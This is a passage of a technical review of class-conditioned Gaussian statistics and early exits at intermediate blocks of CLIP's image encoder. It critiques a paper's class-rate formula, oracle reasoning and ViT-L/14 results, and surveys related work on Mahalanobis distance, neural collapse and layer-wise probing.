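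As printed, however, the formula isn't the exact negative log-likelihood. Dividing by $N$ and dropping constants do no harm, but the variance term lacks its factor of ½ and uses a logarithm to base 2, while the distance term is still in natural units. The variance term is therefore $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9, times too large relative to the distance term. In the example with classes A and B, an activation of 2 changes class:

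| Score at $x=2$ | Class A | Class B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, in natural units | 2.00 | 1.32 | B |
| Class-rate as printed | 2.00 | 3.39 | A |

The point where the choice switches from A to B moves from 1.57 to about 2.67, and accuracy falls from 74% to 68%. The effect is the same as treating A as eight times as common as B. In general, the printed formula favours classes whose activations vary little. If all classes have the same variances, the extra weight does not change the choice.

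The formula may be written incorrectly in the paper. Presta and colleagues also train small modules to predict a class's means and variances from its text embedding, and the loss they give for that training is the exact negative log-likelihood. They don't state which version produced the class-rate accuracies.

The simpler method uses no training and estimates the means and variances from 100 images per class. Variance estimates are much less precise with fewer images. If the activations are normally distributed, the standard error of an estimated variance is about 14% of its value with 100 images and 47% with ten, and a variance can't be estimated from a single image.

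### Correlated neurons and the Mahalanobis distance

To avoid counting copies twice, a model has to record how neurons vary together. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the variance of each neuron on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. If all classes share one such matrix, the model picks the class with the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_c(h)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

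For a single neuron, this is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. When two neurons are nearly identical, the inverse covariance matrix splits the weight of one neuron between them. In the brightness example, it subtracts one neuron from the other, as the linear probe does. Rotating the residual stream does not change the distance, because the means and the covariance matrix rotate with it.

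The drawback is the number of quantities to estimate. For ten classes and 768 neurons, the options compare as follows:

| What the model records besides the class means | Numbers to estimate, with the means | Boundary | Counts copies twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,680 | flat | yes |
| One variance per neuron, shared by all classes | 8,448 | flat | yes |
| One variance per neuron and class | 15,360 | curved | yes |
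| One covariance matrix, shared by all classes | 302,976 | flat | no |
| One covariance matrix per class | 2,960,640 | curved | no |

The class-rate uses one variance per neuron and class. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) used variances shared across classes at each layer of image classifiers to detect images unlike those in the training data. It shows with one-dimensional bell curves that the Mahalanobis distance accounts for the distance between means but ignores differences in variance. Classes A and B differ only in variance, so a shared covariance matrix would not separate them either.

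Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the shared-covariance version to the detection of unfamiliar images. On the last hidden layer of a 34-layer ResNet, picking the class with the smallest distance was about as accurate as the network's own output. They motivate the Gaussian assumption by noting that if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, the class probabilities have the same form as a classifier's softmax output. But other distributions can lead to the same probabilities, so the features of a good softmax classifier aren't necessarily Gaussian.

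Lee and colleagues also measured the distance at several layers and combined the results in a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed and tested it on photos of house numbers. The distance at the last layer alone detected 55% of the house numbers, and the weighted sum detected 91%. Earlier layers therefore contained useful evidence that the last layer lacked or that its Gaussian model missed. However, the task was to detect unfamiliar images, and colours and textures alone can be enough for that.

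Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation*, used the shared-covariance model to classify images from CLIP's final embedding. With 16 images in each of ten classes, they would have only 160 images to estimate a matrix with hundreds of thousands of separate entries, and the estimated matrix would have no inverse. They therefore added a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises the variance in every direction by the same amount. With 160 images and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, that amount is about six times the average variance. Combined with CLIP's zero-shot scores, the method averaged 76.05% accuracy over 11 data sets with 16 images per class, compared with 75.83% for a leading method that needs training.

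In *LE-GDA*, Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues (2026) extended this to intermediate layers. For CLIP's vision transformers, they fitted a separate Gaussian model to the class token after each of blocks 4, 6, 8, 10 and 11, to the normalised class token before the final projection, and to the final embedding. The spread of class scores can differ more than a thousandfold between layers, so a plain average would give some layers almost no influence. They standardised the scores for each image, used validation images to choose up to four models, with repeats allowed, and added the zero-shot scores.

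With 16 images per class, the combination averaged 79.54% over 11 data sets and four CLIP encoders, compared with 78.01% for the Gaussian model of the final embedding. The gain was largest on satellite images (4.9 points) and aircraft types (4.7 points), and close to zero on food, pets and ImageNet. A similar search over several versions of the final embedding gave a median gain of zero, so trying more settings does not by itself explain the improvement. With one image per class, the gain was still 1.2 points. There is then no spread to measure and each model reduces to the nearest class mean, so the useful information must have been in the means.

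However, the gain depended on the validation images. When Maniamfu and colleagues took the layers and settings from the other ten data sets instead, the gain was no longer statistically significant, and without the satellite images it shrank to 0.09 points. They also tried describing each class by several Gaussians. A single Gaussian is a crude description, but with so few images, using more of them lowered accuracy, by 0.1 points with two per class and by 2.1 points with 16.

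### Are the activations bell-shaped?

Presta and colleagues don't test the bell-curve assumption on CLIP. They cite *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022), which is about the conditions under which deep networks can be trained.

The evidence on CLIP concerns its final embedding. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) projected embeddings onto random directions and used a standard test to check whether the results were normally distributed. CLIP's embeddings came closer to a normal distribution than the features of Inception, an older image classifier. Theory also gives a reason to expect this. According to *Shared Gaussianization* (2026), earlier work proved that, under certain assumptions, projections of contrastively trained representations onto a few directions approach a normal distribution as the number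 of dimensions grows.

A bell curve along many single directions doesn't guarantee that the whole vector is Gaussian. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) rescaled CLIP's embeddings so that all directions were uncorrelated and had the same variance. The lengths of the rescaled embeddings didn't follow the distribution expected for Gaussian vectors.

These tests also pool images of all classes, while a Gaussian class model requires activations to follow a bell curve within each class. Pooling two classes with well-separated bell curves gives a distribution with two peaks, and classes that are not Gaussian can still produce a bell curve when pooled.

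Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumption within classes, on the features that image classifiers use for their final scores. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1 has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In SwinV2-B, an image transformer whose final features have 1,024 numbers, the lengths varied much more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them. Extreme values were also more common than a Gaussian predicts, and the classes had different covariance matrices.

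They remedy this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance matrix. On SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the class variances deviated from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Müller and Hein then tested how well 44 ImageNet classifiers detected unfamiliar images, and normalising helped all but three. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images also accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average. It fell from 43.2% to 28.1% for a ViT-B/16 with CLIP pretraining, and from 28.8% to 24.5% for a model with SigLIP pretraining. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularisation. Müller and Hein report that the feature lengths of these models already roughly matched what a Gaussian predicts.

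Normalising CLIP's final embedding doesn't affect the output, since cosine similarity ignores length. The effect of normalising is less clear at block 6, where a token's length affects how much the next update can change its direction. Maniamfu and colleagues normalise the features at every layer, but the class-rate formula has no such step. If the lengths vary as much in CLIP's middle blocks as in SwinV2-B, the class-rate could partly measure length.

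### Variance between and within classes

Class means and variances can also show how well a layer separates the classes without any classifier. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how images vary around the mean of their own class, averaged over the classes. The between-class matrix $\Sigma_B$ describes how the class means vary around their common centre. The trace of each matrix, written tr, adds up the variances of all neurons, which gives a simple ratio:

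$$\text{separation}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}$$

For the dog and bicycle neuron, the means of 2 and 0 are each 1 away from their centre, so the between-class variance is 1. The within-class variance is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5, and the ratio is 0.4. Doubling every activation would multiply both variances by four and leave the ratio unchanged, so the ratio makes it easier to compare layers whose activations differ in size. Many papers report the inverse, where lower values mean better separation.

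The ratio is important in research on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of image classifiers. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) defines the pattern most clearly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for images of a class move towards the class mean, so the within-class variance approaches zero. The class means spread out until all pairs are equally far apart. The classifier's weights line up with the class means, and it ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

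Kim and Yoon use this pattern to detect unfamiliar images. A familiar image is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its Mahalanobis distances to the classes vary more than those of an unfamiliar image. The equal spacing requires at least 999 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it isn't possible in a vision transformer with 768 numbers per token or in the 512-number embedding of CLIP's ViT-B/32.

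Some collapse also occurs in earlier layers. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found it in most hidden layers across a range of architectures and data sets, and it was usually stronger in deeper layers. Almost all of the fall in within-class variance occurred in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. The networks needed only their first few layers to learn simple data sets but used all of them for harder ones. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), the ratio of within-class to between-class variance shrank by a roughly constant factor with each layer.

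In the six-layer networks of *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), a related measure fell with depth and with longer training, while a topological measure of the variation within classes rose. Images of the same class can therefore differ in structured ways even when they seem nearly identical by the ratio.

All these networks learned from class labels, and many of the measurements used the training images. Such a network can pull the images of a class together partly by memorising them. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that when more training labels were wrong, the nearest class mean could separate the training images only at deeper layers. CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels. Captions can distinguish a sleeping dog from a running one, which is a reason for CLIP to keep some variation within the class "dog". Even with class labels,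 collapse is far from complete on hard data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites a ratio of within-class to between-class variation of about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for a subset of ImageNet.

A low separation doesn't prove that a layer lacks class information. For classes A and B, the separation is exactly 0 because the means are equal, yet the likelihood rule is 74% accurate. In the brightness example, the separation is only 0.015, yet a linear probe makes no errors. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measure penalises variance in directions the classifier ignores. Using $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B)$ corrects for such variance, but again requires a reliable estimate of the full covariance matrix.

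With few images, the ratio can also be too high. The mean of 16 images has a variance of one sixteenth of the within-class variance, so even if a layer contained no class information, the class means would differ by chance and the ratio would be about 0.06. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the ratio gives the right baseline.

### How many images is a class name worth?

A Gaussian model can also estimate how many images a CLIP text embedding is worth. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) model the image embeddings of class $c$ as scattered around an unknown mean $m_c$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. They treat the text embedding $t_c$ of the class name as a noisy observation of the same mean, with variance $\tau^2$. Before fitting the model, they subtract the average image embedding from the image embeddings and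 the average text embedding from the text embeddings, because the two kinds lie in different parts of the space.

The best estimate of the mean weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance. The average $\bar x_c$ of $n$ images gets the weight $n/\sigma^2$ and the text gets $1/\tau^2$. Multiplying both by $\sigma^2$ turns these weights into $n$ and $\kappa=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the estimate is

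$$\hat m_c=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\,\bar x_c+\frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,t_c$$

The class name therefore counts as $\kappa$ additional images. If $\kappa$ is 4, it has half the total weight with four labelled images and a fifth with 16.

Bensaid and colleagues measured $\kappa$ by classifying images by the nearest estimated mean and finding the value that gave the best accuracy on validation images. It was 4 for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and 8 for Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP. It was 1 for ShareLock, which adds a lightly trained text component to an image encoder that was trained without text.

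A higher $\kappa$ isn't necessarily better, because it can result from widely scattered images as well as from a well-placed class name. The figure of four images applies to CLIP's final embeddings, where image and text vectors share a space. At block 6, the text embedding can't be treated as an observation of the class mean unless a further mapping connects the two spaces.

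## How well do class-conditioned statistics classify images at each block of CLIP?

Presta and colleagues tested the class-rate on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include frogs and trucks. After each of 12 blocks, they averaged the tokens, estimated the statistics of each class from 100 images, and classified 1,000 test images split evenly among the classes. Stopping every image at the same block is a static form of early exit.

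As a baseline, they used the same 100 images per class but chose the class whose images had the highest average cosine similarity to the test image. The results for ViT-B/32 were:

| Block | Class-rate | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 37% | 33% |
| 4 | 41% | 37% |
| 5 | 48% | 42% |
| 6 | 57% | 50% |
| 7 | 61% | 57% |
| 8 | 65% | 62% |
| 9 | 77% | 70% |
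| 10 | 85% | 76% |
| 11 | 83% | 71% |
| 12 | 82% | 76% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and CLIP's own zero-shot classification gets 91.3%. The class-rate is well above chance after a single block, but it takes nine or ten blocks to get most of the way to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. It is more accurate than cosine similarity from block 2 onwards.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. With 1,000 test images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for an accuracy of 50% and 1.1 points for an accuracy of 85%. When two methods classify the same images, the standard error of the difference depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens for 20% of the images, it is 1.4 points. A difference of one or two points can then easily be due to chance, but the class-rate's lead of 7 to 12 points at blocks 9 to 11 is too large for that. The choice of the 100 images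 per class adds uncertainty, which repeated runs with other images would show. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would have cut the standard errors to about a third.

It is unclear whether the fall in accuracy from 85% at block 10 to 82% at block 12 is real. If it is, averaging the tokens may explain it, because the class token, the only one CLIP uses after the last block, makes up just 2% of the average over ViT-B/32's 50 tokens. Block 12 contains enough information to classify more than 82% of the images correctly, since zero-shot classification starts from its class token and gets 91.3% without any labelled images.

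### Do the variances make the difference?

Presta and colleagues conclude that the distributions of the activations are more informative for early exit than cosine similarity. However, the class-rate rescales every neuron by its spread and uses a separate spread for each class, while the baseline does neither. The rescaling alone might explain the gain, because it stops a few neurons with large values from dominating the result.

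A Gaussian model with one variance per neuron, shared by all classes, would rescale the neurons without using differences in spread between classes. Running it on the same images would show whether those differences help. This model, the nearest class mean and a linear probe fitted to the same 1,000 labelled images would all allow early exit without the text encoder, although Presta and colleagues call cosine similarity the only alternative. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the class information at block 6 lies in the variances and how much in the means.

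The number of images per class matters more at deeper blocks:

| Images per class | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 10 | 29% | 35% | 48% |
| 100 | 32% | 41% | 57% |
| 250 | 34% | 42% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 43% | 59% |

Going from 10 to 100 images raises accuracy at block 6 by 9 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 2. With a single image, accuracy hardly rises with depth. A single image has no variance, so the class-rate needs a substitute value, which Presta and colleagues don't specify. A poor substitute could make the results unreliable at every block, so they don't show that one image holds no more class information at block 6 than at block 2.

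A standard remedy for unreliable variances is to mix each class's covariance matrix with one estimated from all the classes together. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for Gaussian class models fitted to CLIP's final embedding. The shared matrix is more stable because it draws on more images, and the class's own matrix keeps some information specific to that class. The same mixing might raise the class-rate's accuracy with ten images per class.

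### The results for ViT-L/14

Presta and colleagues also tested the larger ViT-L/14, where neither the class-rate nor cosine similarity has a clear advantage given the sampling error. The class-rate is ahead only at blocks 5 to 8, by 2 to 4 points. Cosine similarity is ahead at blocks 1, 3 and 12, and the two methods tie at the other five. The paper reports gains over cosine similarity at almost all blocks for both models, but its results for ViT-L/14 don't support this.

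There is also a problem with the depth of the exits. The paper describes both image encoders as having 12 blocks, but ViT-L/14 has 24. If the 12 exits follow the first 12 blocks, the last one is only halfway through the model. In that case, exit 2 of ViT-L/14 is at the same relative depth as block 1 of ViT-B/32, exit 4 matches block 2, and so on. The accuracies of the class-rate then line up closely:

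| Relative depth | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 25% | 27% |
| 2/12 | 30% | 32% |
| 3/12 | 36% | 37% |
| 4/12 | 41% | 41% |
| 5/12 | 48% | 48% |
| 6/12 | 56% | 57% |

The exits that Presta and colleagues trained very probably cover only the first half of ViT-L/14. Their best trained exit gets 84% at what they call the twelfth block, while Radford and colleagues got 98.0% on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier fitted to the class token at the end of the model. If the last exit were at the end of the model, the class-rate would also be 26 points less accurate there than at the end of ViT-B/32, even though ViT-L/14 is the better model, with a zero-shot accuracy of 96.2%. The evidence on late blocks therefore comes from ViT-B/32 alone.

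### Predicting the statistics from text

The sampled statistics require labelled images of every class. Presta and colleagues therefore also built a version that gets the means and variances from CLIP's text encoder. It adds two small networks at each exit:

- The text-guided exit module, or T-GEM, takes the text embedding of a class description and predicts a mean and a variance for each feature.
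- The "Jumper" takes the averaged activations of an image and maps them to a new set of features, to which those means and variances apply.

The Jumper and the T-GEM are both multilayer networks. Their reported sizes for ViT-B/32 are consistent with a single hidden layer of 128 units in each. A Jumper that maps 768 numbers to 128 and then to 512, the length of the final embedding, would have 164,480 parameters, and the paper reports 164.5 thousand. A T-GEM that maps the 512 numbers of the text embedding to 128 and then to 512 means and 512 variances would bring the total to 362 thousand, which also matches the paper.

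Presta and colleagues trained the modules on CIFAR-10 images, with one text description for each class. They used two losses. If $\tilde h$ is the Jumper's output for an image, $t$ is the text embedding of its class, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the T-GEM's predictions from $t$, the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rate}}=-\log_2\mathcal N(\tilde h\mid\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{sim}}=1-\cos(t,\tilde h)$$

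The rate loss is low when the image's features are likely under the Gaussian predicted for its class. The similarity loss is low when the features point in the same direction as the text embedding. After training, one can choose the class either by the class-rate or by cosine similarity to the text embeddings. For ViT-B/32, the accuracies at a selection of blocks were:

| Block | Rate loss only, class-rate | Similarity loss only, cosine | Both losses, class-rate | Both losses, cosine |
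|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| 3 | 13% | 50% | 48% | 55% |
| 5 | 18% | 62% | 60% | 68% |
| 6 | 26% | 76% | 62% | 77% |
| 8 | 43% | 84% | 78% | 83% |
| 10 | 54% | 91% | 89% | 92% |
| 12 | 54% | 91% | 89% | 91% |

Training on the rate alone gives lower accuracy at every block of ViT-B/32 than the sampled statistics, which need no training. This is probably because the loss has a trivial solution. The Jumper can give nearly the same output for every image, and the T-GEM can predict that output with a tiny variance for every class. The loss is then very low, but the classes are indistinguishable. The similarity loss prevents this because the ten text embeddings differ, so the Jumper must map images of different classes to different directions.

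Adding the rate loss to the similarity loss raises accuracy by 4 to 6 points at blocks 3 to 5 of ViT-B/32. At the other blocks accuracy changes by at most one point, and for ViT-L/14 the change ranges from −1 to +4 points. The rate loss may help in the early blocks of the smaller model, but each setting was trained only once, so the evidence is weak. Presta and colleagues describe the class-rate as a reliable proxy for cosine similarity in the trained modules. In ViT-B/32, its accuracy is within 3 points of cosine similarity's at half of the blocks, but 12 points lower at block 4 and 15 points lower at block 6.

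The trained exits are much more accurate than the sampled statistics (77% versus 57% at block 6). The Jumper has a hidden layer and was trained on labelled images, so it can do some of the processing that CLIP's later blocks would otherwise do. Its higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that the classes are linearly decodable at block 6. Measuring how much a linear classifier can recover would require a linear probe on the same averaged activations.

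The size of the hidden layer had little effect on accuracy once the layer had at least 32 units. At block 6, accuracy was 20% with 16 units, 75% with 32, 77% with 128 and 74% with 1,024. Sixteen units can in principle separate ten classes, so the low accuracy with 16 may be due to training rather than capacity.

Another claim is that the modules predict intermediate activations from text embeddings alone. The experiment can't establish this in general, because the T-GEM only receives ten different inputs, one for each class description. It could memorise a separate set of means and variances for each, as a lookup table would, and ten random vectors might work just as well as the text embeddings. The T-GEM also predicts the Jumper's output, which training has adapted to the T-GEM, rather than CLIP's own activations. A proper test would leave out some classes during training and then predict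 their statistics from their descriptions. If those predictions could classify images of the unseen classes, the text embeddings would have to contain information about the intermediate activations.

Only the late exits are useful for saving computation. Stopping after block 5 removes more than half of the image encoder's parameters, but the best trained exit there reaches only 68% accuracy, 23 points below zero-shot CLIP. Stopping after block 10 loses no accuracy and removes two blocks, or about 14 million of the 86 million parameters. The comparison with zero-shot CLIP also favours the trained exits, since they were trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images. The zero-shot figure depends on the set-up, and *MYOPIA* (2026) reports 89.0% for the same model and data set.

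### An oracle that stops at the first correct block

A dynamic early exit chooses the exit block separately for each image. To estimate how much computation this could save, Presta and colleagues used an oracle with access to the correct label. It stops at the first block that predicts the right class, or at the last block if none does. The oracle classified 94% of the images correctly and stopped before block 6 53.6% of the time. In a blog post for Samsung, they infer that more than half of the inputs don't need full processing.

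This doesn't follow, because the oracle ignores every wrong answer that comes before the right one. Five independent random guesses among ten classes would include the right class 41% of the time:

$$1-0.9^5\approx0.41$$

Twelve guesses would include it 72% of the time. High figures are thus possible even for exits that contain no information about the image.

The exits contain information, and their errors are not independent. Presta and colleagues don't state which exits the oracle used, but the accuracies narrow down the possibilities. With both losses and cosine similarity, the trained exit at block 5 classifies 68% of images correctly, so an oracle using these exits would stop before block 6 for at least 68% of images. The reported 53.6% fits the sampled class-rate on ViT-B/32, which is right for 48% of images at block 5. In that case, "more than half" mostly reflects the accuracy of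 block 5, and images that an earlier block happened to get right add about 6 points. A real system would have to recognise the 52% of images that block 5 gets wrong without knowing their labels.

*The Rescue Effect* gives an idea of how hard this is. Its early-exit system for CLIP decides when to stop from the confidence of the current prediction, the gap between the top two classes, and how much the patch tokens differ from one another. It used a quantised CLIP, whose weights are rounded to 8 bits to save memory. On 10,000 ImageNet photos, the early-exit system and the full model compared as follows:

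| | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 51.6% |
| Only the early-exit system right | 9.5% |
| Only the full model right | 7.1% |
| Both wrong | 31.8% |

An oracle that always picked the right one of the two predictions would be 68.2% accurate. The actual system got 61.1%, and the full model 58.7%.

So some images are classified better with an early exit, but the later blocks of CLIP may not be the cause. The rounding errors grew with depth, which put the full model at a disadvantage. The exits had also learned from 128,117 labelled photos, while the full model classified zero-shot. A trained exit of the same type at the last block raised accuracy to between 59.2% and 59.7%, so training accounts for part of the gain. A fixed exit at block 11 reached 61.4%, slightly more than the system that chose a block for each image, although that system saved more computation.

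### What ten classes can show

If a block sorted the CIFAR-10 images perfectly into animals and vehicles but guessed within each group, its accuracy would be 20%. Each further group it could tell apart would add 10 points, so the 27% at block 1 is less than the 30% that perfect sorting into three groups would give. Colour might be enough to reach 27%, since ships and aeroplanes often have a blue background and frogs and deer a green or brown one. The 85% at block 10 requires telling most of the individual classes apart, which a single cue like colour can't do.

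Presta and colleagues report no results for raw pixels or for an encoder with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy in the first blocks comes from CLIP's training. On handwritten digits, Radford and colleagues got higher accuracy from a linear classifier on raw pixels (92.5%) than from zero-shot CLIP (88.4%). A table of the classes confused at each block would also help show what the blocks represent. If most errors at block 3 are cats classified as dogs, the block already represents something about animals, but if they are ships classified as aeroplanes, it may be responding to the blue background.

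A result on ten broad classes also doesn't carry over to finer ones. Even the final embedding of ViT-L/14 has a zero-shot accuracy of 96.2% on CIFAR-10, 77.9% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 36.1% on types of aircraft. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, *The Rescue Effect* got about 46% from a trained exit at block 8 that used the averaged patch tokens, compared with 58.7% for the full model. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Presta and colleagues got 83% from a trained exit at block 8 and 91.3% from the full model. The two studies also differ in other ways. *The Rescue Effect* used quantised weights, and it names its encoder as ViT-B/32 but counts 196 patches per image, which is the number for ViT-B/16. It got only 22% from the class token at block 8, so the choice of tokens affected accuracy more than the remaining four blocks did.

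The layer-combining method of Maniamfu and colleagues is the closest follow-up to the class-rate, and it supports the general finding that intermediate blocks contain usable class information. But its covariance matrices are shared across classes, so it doesn't use differences in variance between classes and isn't a replication.

Category labels can also miss what the later blocks add. Williams-Lekuona and Cosma (2025), in *Image Complexity-Aware Adaptive Retrieval for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 so that images judged simple could exit after block 8, 12, 16 or 20 of 24, while complex images went through every block. They then tested text-to-image search on COCO photos mixed with 100,000 photos from the web. When any image of the right category counted as correct, the version with an exit at block 8 scored 93.1 for its top ten results, compared with 92.6 for a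 fine-tuned model without exits. When only the exact image described by a caption counted, the version with the exit ranked the right image first in 42.9% of searches, compared with 48.5% for the model without exits. The loss for images that exited early is probably larger, because these figures include images that went through the whole encoder. Fine-tuning had also trained the early blocks to produce embeddings that match text, which the early blocks of the original CLIP were never trained to do.

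## At what depth is each kind of visual information easiest to read?

The class-rate on ViT-B/32 rose over the first ten of the twelve blocks, so object class was easiest to read near the end of the encoder. Other properties, such as the position and distance of objects and the style of a painting, follow different curves across the layers. In several contrastive encoders, the last layer is a poor place to read them.

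### Objects and written words

If someone writes "banana" across a photo of a dog, CLIP may classify the photo as a banana. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used such pictures to compare how information about objects and written words develops over the layers. They took photos from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photo. After every layer, they trained one linear probe on the class token to predict the object and another to predict the word. The encoders came from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and ranged from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG.

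Accuracy for the object rose gradually with depth, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half of the encoder, then rose steeply and passed 99% at the last layer of every model. But a probe on the class token only shows when the word reaches that token, and the patch tokens may have represented the letters much earlier. In ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues also found a few attention heads through which the class token draws heavily on patches that contain text. These heads were all in the second half of the encoder, and accuracy for the word climbed only after their layers.

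Hufe and colleagues found that, within each block, the attention step consistently raised probe accuracy, while the feedforward step tended to lower it. In the module-by-module study of Odonnat and colleagues, probes did best inside the feedforward step. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Odonnat and colleagues probed the hidden layer of that step, whereas Hufe and colleagues probed the class token after the step had added its output.

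The depth at which class information peaks also depends on what a model learns to output. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, measured this without training a classifier. They took 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photos, each pair showing two different objects of the same class. Let $X$ be a layer's vectors for the first photo of every pair and $Y$ its vectors for the second. For each pair $i$, they found the nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$ in $X$ and looked up its rank $r^Y$ among the neighbours of $i$ in $Y$:

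$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. The result is near 0 if neighbours in $X$ are also neighbours in $Y$, and about 1 if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. Since the photos in a pair share little except their class, a low value means that class largely determines which images a layer places close together. The value was lowest in the final layers of DINOv2, which learns image features for use in other tasks, and in the middle layers of ImageGPT, which learns to predict an image piece by piece. One would therefore expect object class to be easiest to read in the late layers of CLIP, because its output has to match captions that often name the object.

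### Perception Encoder layer by layer

The most detailed comparison of tasks comes from the work on Perception Encoder, Meta's contrastive model. Bolya and colleagues froze its largest version, which has 50 blocks and 1.9 billion parameters, and tested features from different layers on classification, questions about images, object detection, depth estimation and tracking. They ran the same tests on AIMv2-3B, which they chose as a leading model trained by captioning, and on DINOv2-g, a leading model trained on images alone.

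As expected, AIMv2 did best on visual questions and DINOv2 did well on spatial tasks. Surprisingly, the intermediate layers of Perception Encoder came close to each model in its speciality, and sometimes matched it. Perception Encoder's performance on most tasks then fell quickly towards the output, though less so on tasks that resembled its contrastive training. The other two models had similar problems with tasks far from their training. For example, DINOv2 read text best in its middle layers and much worse by the end.

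The table gives results for three spatial tasks, with the best layer in brackets and the last layer's score after the arrow. Tracking follows an object through a video by matching patch tokens between frames, without any training. Segmentation assigns a class to every part of an image. Depth is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Blocks | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
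| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24 | 39.4 (17) → 37.1 | 39.4 (19) → 38.3 | 0.366 (19) → 0.397 |
| SigLIP | 27 | 48.7 (16) → 36.3 | 40.1 (22) → 38.3 | 0.339 (21) → 0.369 |
| SigLIP 2 | 27 | 51.4 (15) → 45.3 | 44.0 (24) → 42.9 | 0.306 (25) → 0.329 |
| Perception Encoder | 50 | 56.8 (32) → 42.8 | 41.5 (44) → 38.6 | 0.249 (39) → 0.309 |
| DINOv2-g | 40 | 58.5 (40) → 58.5 | 48.7 (37) → 48.4 | 0.279 (27) → 0.290 |

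In all four contrastive encoders, tracking peaks at an earlier layer than segmentation and depth estimation. The drop from the best layer to the last varies widely. In tracking, it is 14 points for Perception Encoder and 2.3 for OpenAI's CLIP. Perception Encoder drops more mostly because its peak is higher. Even its last layer tracks better than the best layer of OpenAI's CLIP (42.8 versus 39.4), although Perception Encoder is also six times the size and takes images at twice the resolution.

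OpenAI's CLIP doesn't use its patch tokens after the last block, so it is unsurprising that they are weak at the end. This explanation doesn't apply to Perception Encoder, which pools its final tokens with an extra attention block.

Bolya and colleagues found a likely reason why the model's tracking performance peaks early. Up to layer 32, each patch token attends mostly to its surroundings. From layer 33 onwards, several background tokens become "global" tokens that all the others attend to. Tracking compares patch tokens directly, so it can't use the information collected in the global tokens. Depth estimation and object detection use trained decoders that can, and both peak around layer 40.

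For tasks involving language, they connected the encoder to a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the combination on image-text examples. They tried three layers as the source of the image features:

| Source layer | Questions about documents and charts | Captioning | Questions about photos | Questions about videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
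| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

Moving from layer 47 to layer 50 lowers scores on documents and charts by 9.3 points but slightly raises captioning scores, which measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. This makes sense if the last blocks favour information that a caption would mention. A caption for a scanned invoice might say that it is an invoice, but a question about it may depend on one small number in a corner.

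### Are the last layers a decoder?

Bolya and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the earlier layers learn features useful for many purposes, and the last layers act as a decoder that turns those features into one global embedding for comparison with text. General features therefore exist in the model but don't reach its output.

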